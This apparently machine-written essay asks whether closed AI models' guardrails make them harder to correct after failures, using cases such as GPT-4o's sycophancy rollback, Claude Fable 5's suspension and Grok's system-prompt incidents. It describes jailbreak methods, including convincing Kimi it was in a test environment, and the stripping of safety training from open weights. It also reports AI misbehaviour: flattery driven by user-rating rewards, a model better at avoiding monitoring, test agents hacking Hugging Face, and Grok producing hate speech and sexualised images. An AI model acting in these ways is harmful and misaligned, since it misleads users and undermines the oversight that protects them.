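# Guardrails in closed AI models and the difficulty of correcting them after failure

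## The argument and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions, writes text and code and, increasingly, carries out tasks on its own. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Companies release these models in two main ways. The maker of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface (API) that sends each request to the maker's computers and returns the answer. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, run them on their own hardware and alter them.

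Most leading open-weight models come without the data and code that produced them, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), so it is usually wrong to call open-weight models "open source", as people often do. The paper also notes that a company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can take them back afterwards.

Makers of closed models add guardrails, meaning any measures that keep a model from harmful output or action. Some writers argue that guardrails make closed models look safer in the short term but leave them harder to correct once something goes wrong, because only the maker can change them. Opponents answer that a maker can at least patch or withdraw a closed model but can't recall a published one. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), an early statement of this view,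 open release has no "undo" function if serious harm appears. Both sides can be right, because the argument against closed models is mostly about what everyone except the maker can do after a failure, while the reply is mostly about what the maker can do.

### Who can change which guardrail

A closed service usually stacks four kinds of guardrail: refusal training, a system prompt, classifiers and account controls.

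Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it declines certain requests. This is the slowest layer to change, because repairing it means training the model again and then testing the new version. Only the maker can do this for a closed model, with the partial exception that some makers sell fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples the customer supplies. The customer gets a private copy of the altered model. Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed model's protections, according to the literature review in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

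Refusal training is also the only layer included in published weights, and it does not last long there. The same review cites Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues, who did something similar with roughly a hundred examples. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals. Another method, "abliteration", edits a model so that it stops refusing requests of any kind. A search for that word on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

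Most people will never remove a model's safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rightly notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive. But only one person has to do it well because, as Tse and colleagues observe, once somebody uploads a copy without safeguards, many others can get it.

The system prompt consists of standing written instructions that the operator puts before the user's text. In its own app the maker writes them, and a business that builds a product on the API usually adds its own. Changing them takes an edit and no training, so a repair can go live almost at once. So can a blunder. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the model writes the system prompt or leaves it out. Researchers at Mindgard, an AI security company, got past the guardrails of Kimi 2.6 by interfering with these instructions and convincing the model that it was running in a safe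 test environment, CBS News reported. (An input that defeats guardrails in this way is a jailbreak.)

Classifiers are separate models that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. The maker can tighten, loosen or retrain a classifier without changing the main model. This takes longer than editing a prompt but avoids making a new version of the whole model. Developers who release a model's weights can publish a classifier with them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think this is worth doing, but they also say such filters are trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

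Account controls cover identity checks, monitoring for misuse and bans. They take effect within moments of a decision, but they only work on a hosted service. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". If someone runs a model's weights on their own machine, there is no account to ban. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can also ban users and run filters, but this doesn't affect people who run the model elsewhere.

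Publishing a model's weights therefore leaves refusal training as the developer's only guardrail, and outsiders can remove it. But publication also lets outsiders retrain the refusals, add their own filters or fix a fault that the developer has ignored. The argument about long-term control depends on outsiders having this power over open models and lacking it over closed ones.

### The premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

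1. Guardrails lower the harm that a closed model does, for as long as they work.
2. Guardrails can fail, and they can also block the wrong people.
3. When that happens, only the maker can change the model or its guardrails.
4. Outsiders who depend on the maker lack the access and the skill to help.
5. So safety in the short term may cost control in the long term.

Few people dispute premise 1. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) favours open release but acknowledges that several studies found fewer safety problems in closed models. Premise 2 looks equally secure. By 2024, researchers had got past closed models' guardrails by writing requests in a cipher, switching to another language and telling a model to repeat a word. Closed models' guardrails also blocked the wrong people when Hugging Face staff were investigating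 a 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents, and the staff turned to open-weight models instead. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition. Even a customer who fine-tunes a private copy cannot change the model everyone else uses.

The argument depends most on premise 4, whose two halves, access and dependence, are not equally strong. The access half is well supported. Eiras and colleagues complain that APIs often withhold a model's raw scores for each possible next word, which researchers need to study why it answered as it did. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* adds that developers usually cannot set the opening words of an answer, and that most large AI companies show only summaries of a model's reasoning. Some research on a model's internal workings also requires its weights. The dependence half is that a business building on a closed model relies on a component that the model's owner can alter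 or remove without warning.

The part of the argument about skill is weaker, because outsiders can and do practise on open-weight models. By November 2025 those models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A researcher who has spent that year studying how a slightly older open model works has some relevant skill, though the newest closed model may fail in ways hers did not. The claim about skill would be much stronger if open-weight models fell far behind or stopped being released.

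Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion needs a comparison that they don't supply. "Less control" has to mean less than under some alternative, and the obvious alternative is open weights. Tse and colleagues explain that a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the developers who choose to adopt it, while the host of a closed model can roll one out to every user. People who exploit a flaw have good reason to decline the fix, so although anyone can repair their own copy of an open-weight model, nobody can stop all the copies. With a closed model, one company can stop the harm and repair the fault for everybody, but no one else can do either if that company is slow, unwilling or mistaken about what went wrong. How often that happens is an empirical question, so the argument needs cases.

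### Three meanings of "harder to steer"

Writers who say that a closed model is harder to steer after a failure may mean any of three things.

One claim is that people outside the company cannot change the model. This is specific to closed models, and hardly anybody denies it. People can dispute how much harm the lack of access causes and who is harmed.

Another claim is that the maker cannot train the fault away. This has some merit, since Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is difficult in practice to remove once a model has absorbed it. But the difficulty comes from the way models learn, so it affects open and closed models alike. If retraining fails for the maker, it may well fail for a volunteer with a downloaded copy. The difficulty counts against closed models only to the extent that many outsiders working on the problem would find a fix that the maker would miss.

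The remaining claim is that the maker could repair the fault but notices it, or acts on it, too late. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor, and described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as better at avoiding monitoring. That is a problem for any system of control that relies on the maker to spot faults. Open-weight developers are hardly better placed, though, since they can no longer observe their model once they release it. Mindgard told Moonshot about the Kimi jailbreak and had heard nothing back when CBS News wrote about it. Closed makers do see the requests that reach their servers, but even they have a narrow view of what customers do with the answers, as Tse and colleagues concede.

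Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If a company withdraws a faulty model within two days, that counters the charge of delay but doesn't affect the claim about access. Similarly, an experiment in which retraining fails doesn't show how quickly companies react. Much of the public debate shifts from one claim to another, usually from access, which is easy to establish, to retraining or delay, which are much harder.

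### The case for openness in 2024

*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the paper on near- and mid-term risks, is the fullest early statement of the case for open models. Its 25 researchers generally used "open source" to mean releasing the data and code as well as the weights, so releasing only the weights does not provide some of the benefits they describe, such as being able to check training data for toxic content. They surveyed 45 language models and found that developers published weights far more readily than training data or safety tests.

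The paper divides the development of AI into three stages, defined by adoption and technical progress rather than dates. In the near term, people explore existing technology. In the mid term, that technology spreads and grows along a predictable curve, without any radical gain in ability. The long term begins with an advance that makes AI dramatically more capable. For this stage, the paper assumes some form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs well on a wide range of cognitive tasks. It does not specify how well, which makes it difficult to tell when the long term has begun.

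For the near and mid term they listed 14 effects of open release and counted 12 of them as benefits. The two drawbacks both concern safety. People can make open models produce unsafe content, and nobody can roll an open model back or force its users to update. They conceded that a change to the licence affects only users who hear about it and choose to comply, and that if a vulnerability is found after release, no one can fix it in the copies already distributed. The developer of a closed model can restrict access.

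They consoled themselves that attackers would lose interest in old open models as better and more closely monitored closed ones appeared. This is an odd point in a case for openness, because it relies on closed models staying ahead and on their makers supervising them well. It also leaves out the possibility that attackers will switch to newer open models instead.

Eiras and colleagues then criticised four claims that people make on behalf of closed models:

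1. *Closed models have inherently stronger safeguards.* They answered with the record of jailbreaks, and with research suggesting that complete prevention of bad behaviour may be impossible. That establishes that closed guardrails leak. It does not establish that they leak as badly as open ones, and a maker can patch a jailbreak on its own service, whereas nobody can patch a stripped copy on someone else's computer.
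2. *Makers can always restrict access.* Weights can leak, hackers can steal them, and some customers run closed models on their own premises. An early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of its models. This is probably the best of the four replies, since it goes after the main advantage of keeping a model closed. A leaked model may be the worst case of all, because the maker loses the power to recall it and honest outsiders gain no permission to work on it.
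3. *Regulation can make closed developers safer.* They pointed to closed models that came out with poor safeguards or none, and to criminals who ignore regulation anyway. Still, a regulator can order a company to switch off a service. It is much less clear what it would order the holders of a million downloads to do.
4. *The model's provider must deal with every safety problem.* They replied that internet providers, cloud companies, social media platforms and the police already block a lot of harm, and that attackers need money and materials as well as information. If so, control over the model matters somewhat less than either side tends to assume.

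The long-term case is more ambitious, and they themselves called the discussion of AGI "highly speculative". It starts with a scenario where nobody yet knows how to achieve technical alignment, their term for making an AGI follow its creators' intentions. Openness would help by letting far more scientists work on the problem. Researchers outside the companies could also give early warning, because they would see alignment failures while the systems were still in development. And the public could use open systems to monitor closed ones.

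If someone then solves technical alignment, a closed AGI would do what its owner wants, and that owner might be a single government or a company that puts profit first. Eiras and colleagues thought it inconceivable that the present balance of power would survive this. With open models, regulators could check corporations, consumers could protect their own interests, and no party would hold the technology alone. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) later expressed the same worry more sharply, warning of "digital feudalism" if the most capable models stay behind paywalls.

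The point about wider research has held up reasonably well. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety, cites GemmaScope, an openly published set of tools that break a model's internal activity into parts a person can study. The early-warning argument is harder to defend because it works only if the weaker models that outsiders can examine fail in roughly the same way as stronger ones will. The balance-of-power argument holds only if defenders gain about as much from a powerful model as attackers do. People still disagreed about that in 2026, when more than 70 companies defended open weights in a public letter and Anthropic's chief executive doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

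The long-term case is mainly about who would be left to object if the owner of a very powerful model did not want to repair it, which is slightly different from the claim that closed models are harder to repair.

Part of the 2024 case, on cyberattacks, is now out of date. Eiras and colleagues argued that advanced open models added little risk there because security holes unknown to defenders are rare and valuable, models generalise poorly beyond their training data, and there was no evidence that AI could discover such holes. An attacker with a model would have to fall back on known weaknesses and scan the internet for unpatched machines, which they thought existing defences would easily detect. Two years later, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers. Eiras and colleagues had allowed that progress in AI might change their assessment, so they can hardly be faulted. But anyone who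 now relies on their conclusion, that openness adds only a marginal risk beyond what closed models already allow, needs a new argument about cyberattacks.

### Questions for every case

Six questions make failures of closed and open-weight models comparable:

1. When did the failure begin? This is often well before anyone reported it.
2. Who noticed it: the maker, a user, a victim or an outside researcher?
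3. Who was able to act, and did they need anyone's permission?
4. How long did it take to stop the harm, by blocking, switching off or withdrawing the model?
5. How long did the repair take? A repair changes the model or its guardrails so that the failure does not return. A rollback, which replaces the faulty version with an earlier one, stops the harm quickly, but it is a repair only if the earlier version lacked the fault.
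6. What stayed unrepaired? Copies may still circulate, the cause may remain unknown, and some harm to people is beyond anyone's power to undo.

For published weights, the right answer to the fourth question will sometimes be "never". The answers also vary in quality. When a closed model fails, the dates tend to come from the maker, which holds the logs and has a reputation to protect. When somebody misuses an open-weight model on a private machine, there may be no logs that anyone else will ever see.

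## Two closed models taken back: GPT-4o in 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, from every user at once. Anthropic did the same with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, though the US government ordered it to and Anthropic disagreed. These cases are about the best evidence that defenders of closed models have.

### Why GPT-4o began to flatter people

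The April update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing users over giving good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The fault came from the last stage of training, which uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company also decides how much each signal counts.

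The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal can be useful, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If each signal counts for half, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training pushes the model towards flattery. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the thumbs ratings count for more than a third of the total.

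The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

### What the tests missed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to a model before release, generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm done by malicious users, while flattery mainly endangers well-meaning users.

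OpenAI then ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because such tests measure thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, all of which flattery is likely to raise. OpenAI was in effect testing the model with the same kind of feedback that had helped make it worse.

The expert testers came closest to catching the fault. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted its good numbers over the testers' vague unease, and later described this as the wrong call.

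OpenAI's first account, on 29 April, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary, called that explanation "paper thin". OpenAI's second account, on 2 May, was much better. But outsiders learned of the testers' doubts because OpenAI chose to disclose them, and they could not check its explanation of the training.

### The system prompt first, then the rollback

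OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

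The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for about five days, with a corrective prompt for the last day or two. It was sensible for OpenAI to edit the prompt first because that was quick, but the edit didn't change the weights the company had trained towards flattery, so it still had to replace the model.

In the meantime, users could do little except complain, which helped, and write custom instructions asking for blunter answers in their own accounts. They could not return to the old version, and they had little warning of the new one because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. With open weights, users could have kept whichever version they preferred, but a business could also have kept the flattering version if it found that its customers enjoyed the praise.

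OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, including personality and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the checks before release.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version first, in what it called an "alpha" phase.
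- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most, because it would have changed the decision in April. Keeping it requires OpenAI to set aside its own favourable numbers the next time a few testers feel uneasy, and people outside the company might not know if it didn't.

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was probably sycophantic too, though less so. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model "for a while". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cited a *Rolling Stone* report about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argued that the April update had made an existing pattern much worse. OpenAI rolled back the update within days, but that did not help people who had already acted on bad advice.

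GPT-4o's later history shows that a model's popularity can also make it hard to withdraw. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some of them because they had grown attached to it, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A company that earns part of its revenue from subscriptions has a reason to hesitate before withdrawing a model people love, especially when the fault is sycophancy, because the behavior that needs correcting can also be part of the model's appeal.

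### Why Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security holes in software, went to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public, with stronger guardrails meant to block dangerous hacking, but these also blocked some legitimate defenders.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national use either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. It arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for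 everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and the public got Fable back on 1 July. Mythos had returned for some organisations on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed a named list of them to use it without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

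Anthropic's other models kept working, but anyone who had built work around Fable had to switch to a weaker model with at most a few hours' notice. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon*, quoted the British MP Al Carns, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable before the shutdown. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and pointed out that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it.

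### Conflicting accounts of the cause

The first-hand evidence, which is not entirely consistent, consists of Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's two statements, a post by the White House adviser David Sacks and testimony to Congress by Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

In the letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. The two reports can be reconciled because Lutnick named a kind of risk and cited the regulations that deal with it, but didn't explain how Fable or Mythos created it.

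Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its guardrails. Sacks also described a jailbreak, found by a trusted partner he did not name. He said that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused.

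Kessler told a congressional committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He neither confirmed nor denied that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns beforehand. When members asked about the evaluation, he said another part of the Commerce Department was responsible for such work. He also said other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

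The rest of the account is mostly second-hand. Herrera and Nolan (2026) spoke to more than half a dozen people for *The week that changed AI* and reported that Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak before Jassy mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios heard that at least five other companies had also called officials. Sources on the two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. An official described hours of talks early on Friday, while a source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down.

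Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other before the jailbreak. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist, though Sacks denied that this dispute caused the order. Officials had also become uneasy about which foreign companies were getting Mythos, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The weakest claim comes from Semafor, which cited unnamed sources saying the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised the matter with it.

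The Amazon report was very probably the trigger, since Anthropic and Sacks both pointed to a jailbreak despite being on opposite sides. It's much less clear whether the jailbreak would have led to export controls if the government had trusted Anthropic.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic argued from the start that the jailbreak was narrow. In its first statement, it said it had seen the technique find a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. In its second, it added that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit one. That is more worrying, and the company should have mentioned it earlier if it knew.

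Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison with weaker models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk, and anyone determined to misuse the technique could use other models while Fable was offline.

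Anthropic was not a neutral judge of this, but it had some outside support. It showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response did not fit the report. Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

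The government objected partly to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. The criticism has some merit, because Anthropic could have retrained a classifier while Fable stayed online, and it did eventually retrain one. But press accounts collected by Herrera and Nolan suggest that officials also wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, and many security experts say no one knows how to build those.

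The government's legal power to issue the order is also doubtful. Export rules cover the "release" of a technology, but Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that calling this a release would stretch the term considerably, whereas access to the weights would probably count. The rules therefore fit closed models least well, even though those are the models that an order can effectively shut down.

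### What had changed when Fable returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in the Amazon report, but described no change to Fable's weights. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the service notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

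Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It set up a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks and began building a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it started work on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, based on four questions: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first question, since Anthropic's main complaint was that it added little beyond existing tools.

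Even so, Anthropic expected people to find more jailbreaks. In the letter that lifted the controls, Commerce reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. By September, Lutnick was saying that the administration trusted Anthropic, which had "done what we asked", as Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported.

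### Rollback and withdrawal

The six questions for every case get quite different answers here.

| Question | GPT-4o update | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| When did the failure begin? | 24 April 2025, though milder sycophancy was older | 9 June 2026, at launch, if the jailbreak counts as a failure |
| Who noticed it? | Some testers had a vague sense of it; after launch, users and OpenAI | Researchers at Amazon |
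| Who could act? | OpenAI, without anyone's permission | Anthropic, which the government could compel to stop and which needed its approval to resume |
| How long did stopping take? | About three days to the new prompt, five to the end of the rollback | About three days from launch, under five hours from the letter |
| How long did repair take? | Five days, as far as the earlier version was sound | At most 18 days, including the negotiations |
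| What stayed unrepaired? | Harm to people who had acted on the answers, and the older sycophancy | Openness to other jailbreaks, and lost work |

OpenAI could roll GPT-4o back because it updated the model every few months and the previous version was tolerable. Claude Fable 5 had been public for three days and had no earlier version to restore, so Anthropic could only leave its customers with older, weaker models.

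A company also has to notice a fault before it can roll a model back. GPT-4o's sycophancy was very obvious, and many people complained within a weekend. But the users in the A/B test had liked it, and a slightly subtler version of the same fault might have passed for an improvement for months. OpenAI's response is good evidence of how quickly a company can act on an obvious fault, but weaker evidence of how it would handle faults that users enjoy or can't see.

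A model can be withdrawn even if there is no earlier version to restore and its maker doesn't agree that anything is wrong, but withdrawal doesn't fix the model. Fable was no safer on 29 June than on 12 June unless Anthropic had finished the new classifier by then, and the company could have written that classifier while the model stayed available. Withdrawal also affects every user, and here legitimate users lost far more than any attacker who could switch to Kimi. A company avoids most of this harm by acting before release, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

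Both cases count against the claim that makers of closed models act too late, but they support the claim that only the maker has the access needed to repair one. Amazon's researchers could find Fable's weakness and the government could get the model switched off, but only Anthropic could repair it. GPT-4o's users could only wait for OpenAI.

If the government was right about the danger of Fable 5, Anthropic had refused to deal with a serious flaw until it was forced to. If Anthropic was right, the central control that makes closed models easy to stop allowed one government to take a sound product away from users worldwide for 18 days. Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's reading make the second possibility more likely, although the government has not published the evaluation that Kessler said it relied on.

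## Grok: guardrails written as instructions

OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt to limit a fault that came from training. At xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now called SpaceXAI, changes to the system prompt have themselves caused failures. The company's chatbot, Grok, runs in its own app and through the @grok account on X, Musk's social network. Anyone on X can tag the account beneath a post, and it replies publicly.

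For each reply, the model receives the system prompt, the posts in the thread and the user's request together, so if someone at xAI rewrites a line of the system prompt, the change can affect the next reply to every user.

### May 2025: the "white genocide" posts

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the instructions for the @grok account. For several hours that day, Grok spread false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. Users spotted the fault, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

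xAI explained itself late the next day. An employee had made an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, Newsday (2025) reported. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but the employee had got around it, and xAI did not disclose who it was, according to Neowin.

xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier, which makes this one less reassuring. In February someone had instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, and xAI blamed its staff then too, as The Star (2025) noted. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll. When The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI had not clarified whether the May edit was responsible.

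To prevent another unauthorised edit, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

### July 2025: 16 hours of retired instructions

Less than two months later, on 8 July, the @grok account posted antisemitic messages and invoked Hitler. The obvious cause seemed to be a recent change to Grok's published instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

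xAI blamed different lines. By its account, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back instructions that the company had retired. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and ran ablations, which means taking out parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad replies stop. They identified three lines, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2025)). One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply. The last asked for engaging replies that sounded human.

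The instruction about tone did particular damage. xAI found that in a thread full of hate speech, it led Grok to go along with the earlier posts when it should have refused. The instruction looks harmless, and in a thread about football it presumably just produces a chatty reply.

The faulty instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. That puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m., at least three hours after staff first saw the problem. People could still talk to Grok privately while the account was disabled. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the account came back on Saturday 12 July, after xAI had removed the old code and restructured the system.

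Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had thought the posts might come from an early release of Grok 4, the next model, and that a real fix would probably require retraining. Edits to the prompt and filters on the replies would be "Band-Aids", she said in a news report that Value the Markets reposted. xAI's explanation contradicts hers, but outsiders can't easily tell which is right. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, while Grok's account was frozen, so both the model and its instructions may have changed before the account returned.

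Grok 4 soon showed two faults of its own. When someone asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". When someone asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said and tried to agree. According to Willison (2025), xAI patched both faults by adding lines to the prompt. One told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, and the other not to trust outside sources about its identity. The company later added ", even when asked" to the line about identity, which suggests that the first wording hadn't fully worked.

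The surname fault shows that removing a bad instruction may not undo the damage, because Grok's earlier posts had become part of the web it searched. The habit of consulting Musk's views is closer to what Ringer had in mind. xAI attributed that habit to the model's reasoning about who had made it. A line in the prompt tells the model not to act on that reasoning but doesn't train it away.

### January 2026: sexualised images of real people

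In the worst failure, people on X could tag @grok beneath a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them. This had been happening since the summer of 2025, according to Common Sense Media (2026), a child advocacy group, but it increased sharply at the end of December.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or around 270,000 a day, as 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) reported. Common Sense Media reported nearly 6,700 requests an hour for early January, or about 160,000 a day. The first figure is for images and the second for requests, but at either rate a day's delay mattered a great deal. The three million images included at least 23,000 of child sexual abuse, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital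 Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

The companies responded in stages:

- **3 January.** X's safety team made its first official response, after nearly a week of complaints. It blamed users, warned that it could suspend their accounts and announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM* (2026). (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)
- **9 January.** xAI limited image generation and editing through Grok on X to paying subscribers. The standalone Grok app still let people make images without paying, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) pointed out.
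- **14 January.** X said it had stopped the @grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This applied to subscribers too, DW reported. X also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.
- **15 January.** People in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm.

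Reuters also found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users explicitly said the people in them had not consented, according to CNA's October article *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

Some people mistook Grok's output for a response from the company. According to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), Grok generated a widely reported apology for an image of two young girls because a user asked for it. Ashley St. Clair, who is suing over images of herself, told PBS that Grok's replies acknowledged her lack of consent and promised to stop, but that it then made more explicit ones. A chatbot can generate such a promise without any change to its weights, instructions or filters.

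### What regulators achieved

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the investigation "must not take months and months". In October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but was still deciding whether X had complied with the law.

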